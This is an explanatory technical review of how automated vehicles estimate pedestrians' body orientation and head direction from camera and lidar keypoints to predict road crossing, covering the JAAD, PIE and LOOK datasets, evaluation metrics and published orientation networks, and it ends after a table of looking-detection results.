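# Pedestrian Body Orientation and Head Gaze as Cues to Crossing Intent in Autonomous Driving

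## How posture is supposed to reveal whether a pedestrian will cross

Pedestrian crossing prediction uses a vehicle's own sensors to estimate whether a person near the road will step into it within the next few seconds. Automated vehicles need this estimate early, because a car that waits until the person is on the road may have no room left to stop. Braking for everybody near a kerb would also make it hard to drive down a city street. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* that both unsafe action and needless hesitation raise the risk of an accident.

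The most obvious evidence is the person's past path and speed. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) argue in *PIE* that movement is a good cue once a crossing is under way or about to start, but a poor one before that. Someone standing at an intersection has no path to extrapolate, and stepping off the kerb at a bus stop to look for the bus can resemble the start of a crossing.

Posture might reveal an intent to cross that a pedestrian's trajectory does not. In *Agreeing To Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) cite an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which people who were given only pedestrians' trajectories could not judge correctly who meant to cross. They take this as a sign that posture and the movements of legs and head are valuable cues. The experiment shows only that trajectories leave out useful information, which could come from posture but also from the surrounding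 traffic.

### One pedestrian at a kerb

To read posture, a program must first find the body in the camera image. That program is usually a *pose network*, a neural network that finds the keypoints of every person in an image or a lidar (laser) scan. A *keypoint* is a named body point, such as the nose or left shoulder, with a position and a confidence score. *PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that finds 17 keypoints: the nose, and both eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. That makes 34 coordinates per pedestrian per video frame. The eye keypoints mark where the eyes are in the image but don't show where the pupils point.

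Suppose a woman stands at the kerb while an automated car approaches from her left. The car is the *ego-vehicle*, the one that carries the sensors and makes the prediction. Her *body orientation*, the horizontal direction her torso faces, is straight across the street. Her *head orientation*, the direction her face points regardless of where her eyes are looking, is left, towards the car. Her *eye gaze* is on a cyclist a little to one side of the car. A person watching the car's video sees her face turned to the camera and marks her as "looking". This *looking label*, a yes-or-no judgement that a pedestrian is looking towards the vehicle's camera, is wrong because she is looking at the cyclist.

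Even if her gaze does move to the car, she may be too absorbed in a phone call to register it. She would then lack *awareness*, the knowledge that the vehicle is there and approaching, which nobody can observe directly. She wants to reach the shop opposite, so she has a *crossing intention*. But the pedestrian light is red and she lets the car go by, so the *crossing outcome*, what she actually does, is that she doesn't cross in front of it.

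The angles also need a reference line. A *road-relative* angle is measured from the direction of the road, and a *camera-relative* angle from the line of sight to the camera. The woman stands still with her torso at 90 degrees to the road, but the camera sees her nearly in profile from far away and from the front once the car draws level.

In real footage, the steps sometimes happen in the expected order. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, describe a pedestrian who walks towards the kerb looking at her phone, looks up, slows because the car is still moving, and crosses when the driver slows down. But they also describe a woman in a parking lot who starts to cross before looking, then turns to check and carries on when she sees the driver yield. A system that waited for her to turn her head would have received that cue only after she was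 already in the car's path.

### The five premises

The inference from posture to crossing rests on five claims, and they can fail separately.

1. A vehicle can measure the angle of a pedestrian's body.
2. It can measure the direction of the head.
3. Head direction shows where the eyes look.
4. A person who looks at the vehicle is aware of it.
5. Orientation and looking say something about crossing that movement and position do not.

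Not every system needs all five premises. A network that predicts crossing probability from keypoints need not compute an explicit gaze direction, and its designers can ignore premises 3 and 4 as long as its predictions are good. They need both premises if the car is to act on the belief that the pedestrian has seen it. That belief depends on inferring head orientation from the image, gaze direction from head orientation, and awareness from gaze direction. If each inference were correct 90% of the time and failed independently, all three would be correct about 73% of the time.

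Premise 5 has its own difficulty, because a look at the car can suggest either that the pedestrian will cross or that they will wait. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, write that pedestrians often seek eye contact before setting off to make sure the driver has seen them, so a look would suggest that they are about to cross. Other researchers have used head orientation as a measure of awareness, and a pedestrian who is aware of an approaching car has a reason to let it pass. We need data to tell which reading is right on a given street.

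### JAAD and PIE

Most of that data comes from two collections of dashcam video made at York University in Toronto. *TrajFusionNet+* (September 2026) still describes them as the most popular datasets for this task.

JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) consists of 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, cut from about 240 hours of driving. *Are They Going to Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) lists 60 clips from North America and 286 from Europe. The European clips have little geographic variety, since 276 come from one Ukrainian city, Kremenchuk. The weather does vary, and hoods and umbrellas hide faces in snow or heavy rain.

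The annotators drew boxes around all the pedestrians and flagged *occlusion*, where something hides part or all of a person. They labelled behaviour only for pedestrians who interact with the driver or might do so. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* page lists 686 such pedestrians out of 2,786, and 495 of the 686 cross while 191 do not. Their average distance from the car was 6 to 20 metres, compared with 20 to 45 metres for the bystanders, so the behaviour labels describe people fairly close to the car.

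For each of the 686 pedestrians, the annotators noted when the person walked, stood, slowed, nodded or looked. They first separated *looking*, which lasts more than a second, from a *glance*, which lasts a second or less. The distinction matters because models in this field typically use only about half a second of video for each prediction, and a glance can end before that clip begins.

Papers describe the looking label differently. The JAAD paper groups looking and glancing under "attention", which it defines as the way the pedestrian becomes aware of the vehicle. This definition presupposes premises 3 and 4. *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018) describes the same tag as head orientation, and *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) calls it "gaze state". Head orientation is probably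 the most accurate of the three descriptions, because the annotators had only dashcam video.

PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) followed in 2019, with over six hours of continuous driving in downtown Toronto, all in daylight and dry weather. It covers 1,842 pedestrians and, unlike JAAD, records the car's speed and heading. JAAD's behaviour labels are skewed towards people who cross, whereas PIE, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), includes everyone close to the road, whatever they do in relation to the car.

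### Wanting to cross and crossing

The two datasets differ most in how they treat intention. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) defines intention as a state of mind that comes before the action and may not lead to it. The "crossing" label in both datasets records an outcome, namely whether the camera caught the pedestrian crossing in front of the ego-vehicle.

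The PIE dataset includes a separate label meant to capture intention. Viewers watched about three seconds of video of each pedestrian, cut off before the moment of decision, and judged whether the person wanted to cross the street. Five viewers in a laboratory and ten online rated every clip on a five-point scale, and the average rating became the label. The averages were very consistent, at 0.97 for the laboratory group and 0.93 for the online group, where 1 is perfect agreement.

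By these labels, 512 pedestrians wanted to cross and did so in front of the car, 898 wanted to but did not, and 430 did not want to. (The counts on York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page differ by a few.) Only two people crossed whom the viewers had not labelled as wanting to. Wanting to cross was therefore nearly a precondition for crossing, but 64% of those who wanted to did not cross in front of the car. Whether they crossed also depended on lights, gaps in traffic and the driver's behaviour. A predictor that correctly identified everyone who wanted to cross would therefore produce 898 false alarms if it were graded on who actually crossed in front of the car.

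Rasouli and Kotseruba stress that the intention labels are viewers' estimates, not ground truth, because nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended. High agreement shows that viewers interpreted the scenes similarly, but not that they were right. The viewers presumably used posture, so a model that learns to predict these labels from body and head direction may partly be learning how onlookers interpret posture.

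JAAD has no such estimate. Its annotators labelled bystanders "no intention" and everyone else the opposite, and Rasouli and Kotseruba, who made the dataset, decline to use these labels because the labels do not reflect what pedestrians intended. An older description of the data, *JAAD Behavioral Annotations*, does include a separate code for people with no intention of crossing, such as those waiting for a bus or chatting at the kerb.

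The literature mostly ignores the distinction between intending to cross and crossing. Rasouli and Kotseruba found "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally common in paper titles and texts, and with few exceptions both terms meant predicting what the pedestrian does. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) still calls "Crossing" and "Not Crossing" intention labels. A claim that some posture "reveals intention" therefore usually means that the posture helped predict whether the pedestrian crossed, typically one to two seconds ahead.

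### How to read the scores

A count from JAAD itself can serve to explain the usual measures. In *Agreeing To Cross*, Rasouli and colleagues sorted 654 pedestrians by what they did and in which order. Leaving out the 245 whom the camera first caught already crossing, 409 remain. Take the crude rule "whoever looks or glances at the traffic will cross":

| | Crossed | Not seen to cross |
|---|---|---|
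| Looked first | 224 | 92 |
| Did not look | 37 | 56 |

*Precision* is the share of the rule's alarms that were right, here 224 of 316, or 71%. *Recall* is the share of actual crossings that the rule flagged, here 224 of 261, or 86%. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.78.

An even cruder rule, "everybody crosses", also has an F1 of 0.78, with 64% precision and 100% recall. F1 ignores the bottom right cell, which counts the people a rule correctly leaves alone, and that is where a car that brakes for everyone fails. The table is only an illustration, since the annotators saw whole clips, while a car would have to decide partway through, and they considered the intentions of the 56 ambiguous.

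Real models give each pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the car reacts. Two measures don't require choosing a threshold. *AUROC* (AUC in some papers) is the chance that a randomly chosen pedestrian who crossed has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5. The looking rule scores 0.62 and "everybody crosses" scores 0.5, so AUROC separates two rules that F1 could not. *Average precision* (AP) is the average of the precision over all levels of recall as the threshold is lowered.

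A model that guesses at random gets an average precision (AP) roughly equal to the share of pedestrians who cross, so an AP means little without that share. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) explains that researchers use two versions of the JAAD dataset. JAADbeh includes only the pedestrians with behaviour labels, while JAADall adds some 2,100 bystanders, none of whom cross. By York University's counts, about 72% of the pedestrians cross in JAADbeh and about 18% in JAADall. An AP of 0.7 would therefore be no better than guessing on JAADbeh but a strong result on JAADall.

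The same check applies to *Are They Going to Cross*, the first published attempt to predict crossing from JAAD. Rasouli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 315 pedestrians at or near the kerb. It scored 39% using only walking and looking, and 63% when the street layout was added. They read this as evidence that context matters, and the gain of more than 20 points supports that. But 234 of the 315 pedestrians crossed, so if the figures are accuracies, as the text describes them, a program that always answered "crosses" would have scored 74%.

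## Measuring which way the body faces

People usually walk the way their body faces, so a tracker can roughly estimate a walking pedestrian's body orientation from their direction of travel. Someone waiting at the kerb isn't moving, so their orientation has to be estimated from the body itself. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Human Orientation Estimation Under Partial Observation*, describe the same problem in robots that follow a person, because a robot that infers orientation from the direction of travel fails when the person turns on the spot. The tracker of Chen, Heili and Odobez (2011) allows for this by tying body direction tightly to the direction of movement when a person moves fast, and loosely when they move slowly.

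Engineers either calculate the body's orientation from the 3D positions of its joints or train a neural network to estimate the angle from an image.

### Computing the angle from shoulders and hips

Kim, Ka and colleagues (2020), in *A Real-Time Predictive Pedestrian Collision Warning Service for Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*, use geometry. Their system relies on a fixed camera at an intersection and warns approaching drivers about pedestrians who are likely to cross. An off-the-shelf program fits a model of the human body to each pedestrian and returns joint positions in 3D. The two shoulders and the midpoint of the hips define a plane, roughly that of the chest, and the torso faces along the perpendicular to it:

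n = (s_L − h) × (s_R − h)

Here s_L and s_R are the left and right shoulders, h is the mid-hip, and × is the cross product, which gives a vector perpendicular to both inputs.

In this made-up example, coordinates are in metres, with x pointing to the right of the picture, y up, and z from the pedestrian towards the camera. The mid-hip is at (0, 0, 0), the left shoulder at (0.173, 0.5, 0.1) and the right shoulder at (−0.173, 0.5, −0.1). The left shoulder is on the right of the picture because the person roughly faces the camera. The cross product of the vectors from the mid-hip to the left and right shoulders, in that order, is (−0.1, 0, 0.173). The torso therefore points mostly towards the camera but is turned arctan(0.1 / 0.173), or 30 degrees, towards the left of the picture.

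Depth errors are the main weakness of this calculation. If the program placed the left shoulder 5 cm too far from the camera, the result would be 23 degrees. A single camera also measures depth less accurately than the other two dimensions. *MEBOW* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a 3D pose network on laboratory recordings and found average joint errors of 39 mm in depth, but only 15 and 17 mm along the other two axes.

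Kim and colleagues tested their formula on 309 images from TUD, an older collection of pedestrian photographs, without training on any of them. The mean error was 23.4 degrees and the largest was 85.7 degrees, so the formula never mistook a front for a back. It came within 45 degrees of the right answer for 89.3% of the images, but within 22.5 degrees for only 54.1%. Human labellers come within 22.5 degrees 90.7% of the time. Kim and colleagues suspect their zero direction does not line up with the dataset's and propose a calibration step to correct this.

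Their crossing predictor then uses 1 − cos θ as an input, where θ is the angle between the torso's direction and the vehicle's direction of travel. The value is 0 when both point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Kim and colleagues chose it because perpendicular paths lead to collisions and parallel ones do not. But a pedestrian who faces the road and one who faces the shop windows behind the pavement both score 1, so the predictor would need its other inputs to distinguish them.

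### Why flat keypoints are weak evidence

Many crossing predictors use 2D rather than 3D keypoints, such as the 34 coordinates per person in PIP-Net. Body angle is hard to estimate from 2D keypoints when the pedestrian is far away.

Suppose a pedestrian's shoulders are 0.4 m apart and she stands 20 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. When she faces the camera, her shoulders span 1,000 × 0.4 / 20 = 20 pixels. When she turns by 30 degrees, they span 20 × cos 30°, or 17.3 pixels, so the turn moves the shoulder keypoints only 2.7 pixels closer together. If each keypoint has a typical error of 1.5 pixels, their separation has a typical error of about 2.1 pixels, and a measured 17.3 pixels could mean any angle from roughly 14 to 40 degrees. A pedestrian who faces the camera and has shoulders 0.35 m apart would also produce about the same measurement.

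The separation is least informative when the pedestrian faces the camera, where a 10-degree turn changes it by 0.3 pixels, compared with 3.5 pixels near profile.

Even a perfect measurement of shoulder width would leave four possible orientations. Shoulders span 17.3 pixels when the torso is turned 30 degrees to either side of facing the camera, and also when it is turned 30 degrees to either side of facing directly away. The left and right labels on the keypoints separate front from back, because a person's left shoulder is on the right of the picture when they face the camera and on the left when they face away. But the labels don't show which way the person has turned. The position of the nose is a hint, since it shifts towards the side they turn to, but it shifts the same way when they turn only their head.

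The result therefore depends on labelling the left and right shoulders correctly. If a pose network swaps them, a 2D method confuses front with back, and the 3D formula reverses the cross product, which turns the answer by exactly 180 degrees. *FISICA* (2026) describes a posture-assessment service that computes the tilt of the line between the shoulders. In 3.8% of cases, the pose network had swapped left and right, which turned a small error into one of nearly 180 degrees. Where the shoulders were less than 40 pixels apart, 9.4% of the results were reversed. These rates may not carry over to pedestrians, because tilt is not the same as horizontal direction, but the pedestrian in the example is well below the 40-pixel mark, with only 20 pixels between her shoulders.

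Rare reversals also make average errors hard to interpret. A program that is off by 1 degree for 96% of people and by 180 degrees for the other 4% has a mean error of about 8 degrees, the same as a program that is always off by 8. A car could tolerate the constant error, but the reversals would make it treat some people who face the road as if they had their backs to it. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers within 5, 15 and 30 degrees of the true direction because a few large errors can dominate the mean.

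A network that learns from all the 2D joints can estimate orientation more accurately than the shoulder example suggests. Zhao and colleagues tested Monoloco++, which estimates orientation from 2D joint positions, on fully visible people and found a mean error of 12.5 degrees. Networks that also used the image had errors of 8.1 and 8.4 degrees on the same test. The image shows cues that joint positions leave out, such as a face, a backpack or the direction of the shoes.

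### Learning the angle from the picture

A network can learn the angle directly if it has enough labelled examples. TUD had only about 5,000 images, originally sorted into eight directions. To build a larger dataset, MEBOW, Wu and colleagues had labellers set an arrow, in steps of 5 degrees, for each of 133,380 people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Coarse classes are still used for small images. *Lightweight Pedestrian Head-Orientation Recognition Network for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction* (2026), for example, sorts low-resolution heads into eight directions.

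The network of Wu and colleagues takes a picture cropped to one person and outputs 72 numbers that add up to 1, one for each 5-degree bin. Training reduces the squared difference between these numbers p_i and a target curve φ_i:

L = Σ (p_i − φ_i)², with φ_i = exp(−d_i² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The curve is a bell centred on the correct bin, and d_i is the number of bins between bin i and the correct one, counted the shorter way round the circle. The best results came with σ = 4 bins, or 20 degrees. If bin 0 is correct, its target is 0.100, the target for the adjacent bin 71 is 0.097, and the target for bin 36, on the opposite side, is practically zero. A standard classification loss would penalise a 5-degree miss as heavily as a 180-degree miss, and training did not converge when Wu and colleagues tried such a loss. *Towards Fine-Grained HBOE with Rendered Orientation Set and Laplace Smoothing*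 raises the same objection to all-or-nothing labels and also smooths them.

JointBDOE, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2022) presented in *Joint Multi-Person Body Detection and Orientation Estimation via One Unified Embedding*, works on the whole picture. It is an object detector that outputs one extra number per person, the angle divided by 360. Its loss handles the wrap-around explicitly:

L = min( |ô − o|², (1 − |ô − o|)² )

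where ô is the predicted value and o the true one. If the true angle is 359 degrees and the network outputs 1 degree, the plain difference is 0.994, as if the answer were almost a full turn out. The second term gives 0.006, which corresponds to the real error of 2 degrees.

Burgermeister and Curio (2022), in *PedRecNet*, combine geometry with learning. Their network estimates the 3D joints, then predicts the body angle from both the joints and the image features, so the image can compensate for a misplaced joint. It also predicts a head angle, but they could test this only on simulated pedestrians because they knew of no large public dataset of full-body images with head-orientation labels.

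Researchers have scored the following five networks on the MEBOW test pictures, which makes their errors comparable:

| Source | Year | Input | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2020 | One cropped person | 8.4° |
| Burgermeister and Curio | 2022 | One cropped person | 9.7° |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2022 | Whole picture | 11.2° |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | One cropped person | 8.1° |
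| *A Novel Student Engagement Analysis of Real Classroom Teaching* | 2025 | Whole picture | 10.6° |

Accuracy on this test has barely changed since 2020. The 2025 entry is a newer version of JointBDOE, applied to pupils in classrooms. It appears less accurate only because it must also detect the people in each image, whereas Wu and colleagues cropped theirs using COCO's hand-drawn boxes. But JointBDOE processes each image once, however many people are in it, which matters on a busy street.

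The test is also easier than a real street. Wu and colleagues left out people whose direction was ambiguous. When Zhou and colleagues put the difficult cases back, including tiny and heavily hidden people, their method's mean error rose from 11.2 to 17.8 degrees. For *A Novel Student Engagement Analysis of Real Classroom Teaching* (2025), it rose from 10.6 to 16.1. If both 2025 figures come from the same trained network, its error on the restored people alone averages about 25 degrees. That estimate is uncertain because the reference angles for those people came from the MEBOW network, not from human labellers.

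Some of the remaining error comes from mistakes in the labels. Burgermeister and Curio checked the 159 people for whom their network's estimate differed from the label by more than 45 degrees and found that 37 of them were labeled incorrectly.

Moving to a new dataset reduces accuracy by more than the differences between these networks. Wu and colleagues' network had a mean error of 14.3 degrees when trained on MEBOW and tested on TUD's pedestrians, and 32.2 degrees when trained on TUD and tested on MEBOW. Burgermeister and Curio trained a network only on simulated people and got an error of 16.1 degrees on MEBOW, which is respectable given how easy simulated labels are to produce. For a new camera on a new street, an error of about 15 degrees is therefore more realistic than 8. That is accurate enough to distinguish someone facing across the road from someone facing along it, since these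 directions are 90 degrees apart, but not to detect the first 15 degrees of a turn towards the kerb from a single frame.

Wu and colleagues also compared geometry with learning directly by computing angles from estimated 3D poses on the same MEBOW pictures. The mean error was 26.2 degrees when they trained the pose network on laboratory recordings and a standard set of 2D poses, and 13.9 when they added COCO's 2D poses. It fell to 11.0 when they also trained the network on MEBOW's angles. So most of the geometric method's error came from the training data, and little from the formula itself.

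A car would also benefit from a measure of how reliable each angle is. The 72 numbers resemble probabilities, but they are a poor guide to reliability because training pushes them towards a bell curve of fixed width, and they tend to keep that shape even when the answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues added a separate confidence output c between 0 and 1. During training, the system mixes the network's answer with the correct one in the proportion c to 1 − c before scoring it, and adds a penalty of −log c. Lowering c therefore reduces the loss on a bad answer but increases the penalty. The network learns to output a low c for pictures on which it tends to be wrong, such as those in which much of the body is hidden.

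### What lidar adds

A lidar scanner measures distance directly, which the geometric route does not. *Multi-modal 3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Weak Supervision in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes a pose system built at Waymo, the robotaxi company, that combines lidar with a camera. One network scores how likely each of 13 keypoints is to be at each spot in the camera image. The system then projects every lidar point into the image and attaches the scores from the spot where it lands. A second network takes 256 of these points and outputs the keypoints in 3D.

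In a test on 986 pedestrians with hand-labelled 3D joints, the system's average joint error was 13.9 cm for the camera-only version, 10.8 cm for lidar alone and 10.3 cm for both together. The "camera-only" version still took its depths from nearby lidar points, so the error would probably be larger in a car without lidar.

Lidar located the joints that define the torso more accurately than the camera did. The accuracy score for shoulders rose from 65% with the camera to 77% with lidar alone, and the score for hips rose from 58% to 79%. The score for the nose was about 24% with either sensor alone and only 30% with both. Lidar therefore helps with body orientation much more than with head orientation.

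*HUM3DIL* (Zanfir, Zanfir and colleagues, 2022), a later system from Google and Waymo, cut the average joint error to 6.7 cm, compared with 9.2 to 10.8 cm for the alternatives listed in the paper. It takes 8 milliseconds per person on an ordinary graphics card. As in the MEBOW test, the system was given the correct box around each person.

Both Waymo papers evaluate joint positions rather than angles, but trigonometry gives a rough estimate of the angle error. For a pedestrian facing the car with shoulders 0.4 m apart, a depth error of 6.7 cm in one shoulder makes the torso angle wrong by about 10 degrees. If both shoulders are off by that much, the angle is still right when the errors are in the same direction, but wrong by 19 degrees when they are in opposite directions. Lidar therefore reduces the geometric method's error to the same range as the learned method's.

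Depth data can do better under easier conditions. *Body and Head Orientation Estimation from Low-Resolution Point Clouds in Surveillance Settings* (2023) reports a mean body orientation error of 5.2 degrees from fitting an ellipse to the points on a person. The test used a static dataset in a surveillance setting, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the method would be from a moving car 30 m away.

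### Estimating head and body together

Head orientation can also help estimate the body angle. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Joint Pedestrian Head and Body Orientation Estimation*, Flohr, Dumitru-Guzu and colleagues (2015) ran separate sets of detectors for the head and the body, with each detector tuned to one direction. They converted the responses into a probability for every angle, then estimated both angles jointly under anatomical constraints and smoothed the result over time.

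The constraint works because a neck can turn only perhaps 80 degrees to either side. Suppose the body detectors give 55% to "facing away" and 45% to "facing the camera", a typical front-back confusion, while the head detectors give 90% to "facing the camera" and 10% to "facing away". A head cannot point backwards over its own torso, so only the two matching combinations are possible. Their weights are 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 for both facing the camera and 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 for both facing away, so the probability that the body faces the camera rises from 45% to 88%. The torso can also constrain the head. If the torso is clearly in profile, more than half of all head directions are ruled out.

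Constraining the head and body estimates together makes them dependent, so a large error in the head estimate also shifts the body estimate. A constraint that excludes only impossible poses still allows a glance over the shoulder, but one that pulled the head towards the torso would shrink the difference between their angles that shows a pedestrian is checking for traffic.

Flohr and colleagues tested the method on 65 pedestrian tracks recorded in realistic traffic by a stereo camera on a vehicle. The mean error was about 21 degrees for the head and 19 for the body, up to 15 degrees better than simpler methods. These figures are over a decade old and the detectors are obsolete. The MEBOW network's error is 8 degrees, but it was measured on photographs rather than from a vehicle in traffic, so the difference between the two results overstates the progress.

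### From the camera's angle to the road's

Most of these methods estimate the body's angle relative to the camera, but predicting a crossing requires its angle relative to the road. To convert the first angle to the second, a system needs the pedestrian's *bearing*, the angle between the camera's forward direction and the line from the camera to the pedestrian.

Return to the woman at the kerb, who stands 3 m to the right of the camera's path and faces straight across the road. Call her bearing β, and let α be the angle between her torso and the line from her to the camera. For a camera that points along the road, her road-relative angle θ is

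θ = α + β, with β = arctan(sideways distance / distance ahead)

where θ = 0 means that she faces back along the road towards the traffic, and θ = 90 degrees that she faces straight across. She doesn't move, so θ stays at 90, but α does not:

| Distance ahead | Bearing β | Angle from facing the camera α |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5.7° | 84.3° |
| 10 m | 16.7° | 73.3° |
| 5 m | 31.0° | 59.0° |

The system can work out β without knowing her distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, she appears 100 pixels right of the picture's centre at 30 m and 600 pixels right of it at 5 m, so her bearings are arctan(100 / 1,000) and arctan(600 / 1,000). A cropped picture loses this information unless the system keeps the crop's position. If the car is turning or stands at an angle to the road, the system must also add the difference between the car's heading and the road's direction.

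Without the conversion, she seems to turn towards the car as it approaches. In half a second, about the length of clip that crossing predictors typically use, a car travelling at 36 km/h moves from 10 m to 5 m and her apparent angle changes by 14 degrees. Between 30 m and 25 m, it changes by only about 1 degree. The false turn is negligible at long range, but at short range, where the car has the least time to correct a mistake, it is about as large as the measurement error. PIE's heading data let researchers correct for the car's turns. JAAD has no heading data, and a model trained on its raw keypoints has to learn to separate the pedestrian's movements from the car's.

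## Detecting from nose, eye and ear points whether a pedestrian is looking

Whether a pedestrian is looking at the car depends on the angle of their gaze relative to the camera, so a detector doesn't need to convert that angle to the road's direction. A pedestrian who faces the camera counts as looking, whichever way the road runs. Cantarini, Figari Tomenotti and colleagues note in *HHP-Net* (2021) that the eyes can point up to 35 degrees away from the head. But the pupils of someone several metres from a car are usually too small to make out, so detectors rely on the direction of the head.

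### What five points show about the head

Pose networks commonly mark five points on the head: the nose, both eyes and both ears. From the front, the nose appears midway between the ears. As the head turns, the nose moves towards the ear turning away from the camera.

Suppose the ears are 15 cm apart and the tip of the nose is 11 cm in front of the line between them. After a turn of θ degrees, the nose appears 11 sin θ cm to the side of the ears' midpoint, and each ear appears 7.5 cos θ cm from it. The ratio of these distances is

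r = 11 sin θ / (7.5 cos θ) ≈ 1.47 tan θ

The ratio is 0 when the person faces the camera, 0.26 when they turn 10 degrees and 0.85 when they turn 30. It reaches 1 at 34 degrees, where the nose lines up with the far ear. Distance hardly affects the ratio because both lengths shrink by about the same factor in the image.

Small turns are easier to detect from the position of the nose than from the width of the shoulders. For a pedestrian 20 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-degree head turn moves the nose by about 1 pixel in the image, while the same turn of the torso changes the shoulder separation by 0.3 pixels. But because heads are small, even small keypoint errors correspond to large angles. If each keypoint has a typical error of 1.5 pixels, the nose's offset from the ears' midpoint has a typical error of 1.8 pixels, equivalent to about 20 degrees of head turn at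 20 m and 10 degrees at 10 m.

The confidence scores help with larger turns because they indicate which points are missing. A head in profile hides the far eye and ear, and a head seen from behind hides the nose and both eyes. OpenPose, a widely used pose network, returns zero for both the position and the confidence of a point it can't find, as Dias, Malafronte and colleagues explain in *Gaze Estimation for Assisted Living Environments* (2019). Two visible ears and no nose suggest the back of a head, though a scarf or a blurred picture can also prevent the network from finding the nose.

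A simple formula makes poor use of these points. Kim and colleagues' intersection system estimates joints in 3D and draws a line from the middle of the head to the midpoint of the eyes. That line is only about 10 cm long, so a sideways error of 3 cm at one end turns it by 17 degrees. Dias and colleagues compared another formula, based on the nose and the line between the eyes, with a neural network of only 283 parameters. The network multiplies each coordinate by a factor that depends on its confidence, so missing points have little influence. On the same 4,258 photographs, the mean error was 42.6 degrees for the formula and 19.4 degrees for the network. The reference directions ran from the person's eyes to whatever annotators thought the person was looking at, so some of the error comes from people whose eyes and head pointed in different directions.

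With large, clear faces, five points are enough for much better estimates. In *Nose, eyes and ears*, Gupta, Thakkar and colleagues (2018) fed a small network 15 numbers, the two coordinates and the confidence of each point. Its mean error for horizontal head turns was 3.6 degrees on laboratory recordings and 9.6 degrees on faces collected from the web. When they replaced each point's coordinates with a map of how likely the point was to be at each position, the error on the web faces fell to 6.2 degrees. Cantarini and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of each angle and found it lowest for frontal views, which a system that detects looking has to recognise.

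### From keypoints to a yes or no

In *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?*, Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues (2021) train a network to predict whether a person is looking at the camera, without computing an angle.

An off-the-shelf pose network called OpenPifPaf, designed for crowds and low-resolution images, first finds 17 keypoints per person. The system then rescales each keypoint's pixel coordinates (u, v):

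û = (u − u_hip) / w_box + u_hip / w_image

v̂ = (v − v_hip) / h_box

Here (u_hip, v_hip) is the midpoint of the hips, w_box and h_box are the width and height of the box around the person's keypoints, and w_image is the width of the image.

For example, in an image 1,920 pixels wide, a woman's hips might be at (1,440, 600) and her nose at (1,450, 535), with a bounding box 50 pixels wide and 150 high. For her nose, û = 10/50 + 1,440/1,920 = 0.95 and v̂ = −65/150 = −0.43. If she stood half as far away in the same pose, with her hips at the same point in the image, the box's dimensions and the nose's offsets from the hips would both double, so û and v̂ would stay the same.

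The formula discards the person's size and vertical position in the picture but keeps the horizontal position. Belkada and colleagues keep it because it may help the network relate the posture to the camera's position. It could also let the network learn patterns specific to the training streets, such as people on one side of the picture looking more often. Because the formula removes size, only the confidence scores can suggest that a face was, say, 8 pixels wide and its keypoints unreliable.

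The rescaled coordinates and confidence scores go into a network of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The network has about 411,000 parameters, few for an image task. Shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, and training randomly switches off some units to keep the network from memorising its examples. The network outputs a number p between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log p for people labelled as looking and −log(1 − p) for the others, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one.

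The network classifies each frame separately, so it can't distinguish the start of a head turn from its end. It takes 0.8 milliseconds, but finding the keypoints took another 602 on the older graphics card that Belkada and colleagues used. The whole process took 626 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 36 km/h travels about 6 m. A faster version of the pose network cut the total to 328 milliseconds but lowered the average precision (AP) on JAAD from 85.9 to 82.6. The quality of the keypoints therefore limits the detector, and newer hardware would remove much of the delay.

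### Tests on JAAD and LOOK

JAAD and PIE contain hundreds of thousands of labelled pedestrian images, but many show the same person a fraction of a second apart. To test the detector on more people and places, Belkada and colleagues built LOOK, a dataset of 13,048 pictures of 7,944 different pedestrians. The pictures come from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and from JRDB, which a small robot recorded on the Stanford University campus. Four online workers labelled every picture, and the dataset includes only labels that at least three of them agreed on.

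About 7,100 of the pedestrians in LOOK come from nuScenes. But roughly 39,000 of its 57,000 labelled instances (one person in one picture) come from JRDB, which was recorded from a campus robot and contributes only 399 people. An average over LOOK therefore mostly reflects people near that robot.

Belkada and colleagues trained several versions of the detector on JAAD and tested them on all three datasets. They balanced each test set so that half the people were looking, which means guessing would give an AP of about 50.

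| Input | JAAD | PIE | LOOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five head points | 86.3 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| All 17 points | 85.9 | 83.8 | 92.5 |
| Body points without the head | 76.4 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| Head picture, best network on JAAD | 79.7 | 74.2 | 83.4 |
| Picture of the eye region | 77.4 | 70.6 | 81.8 |

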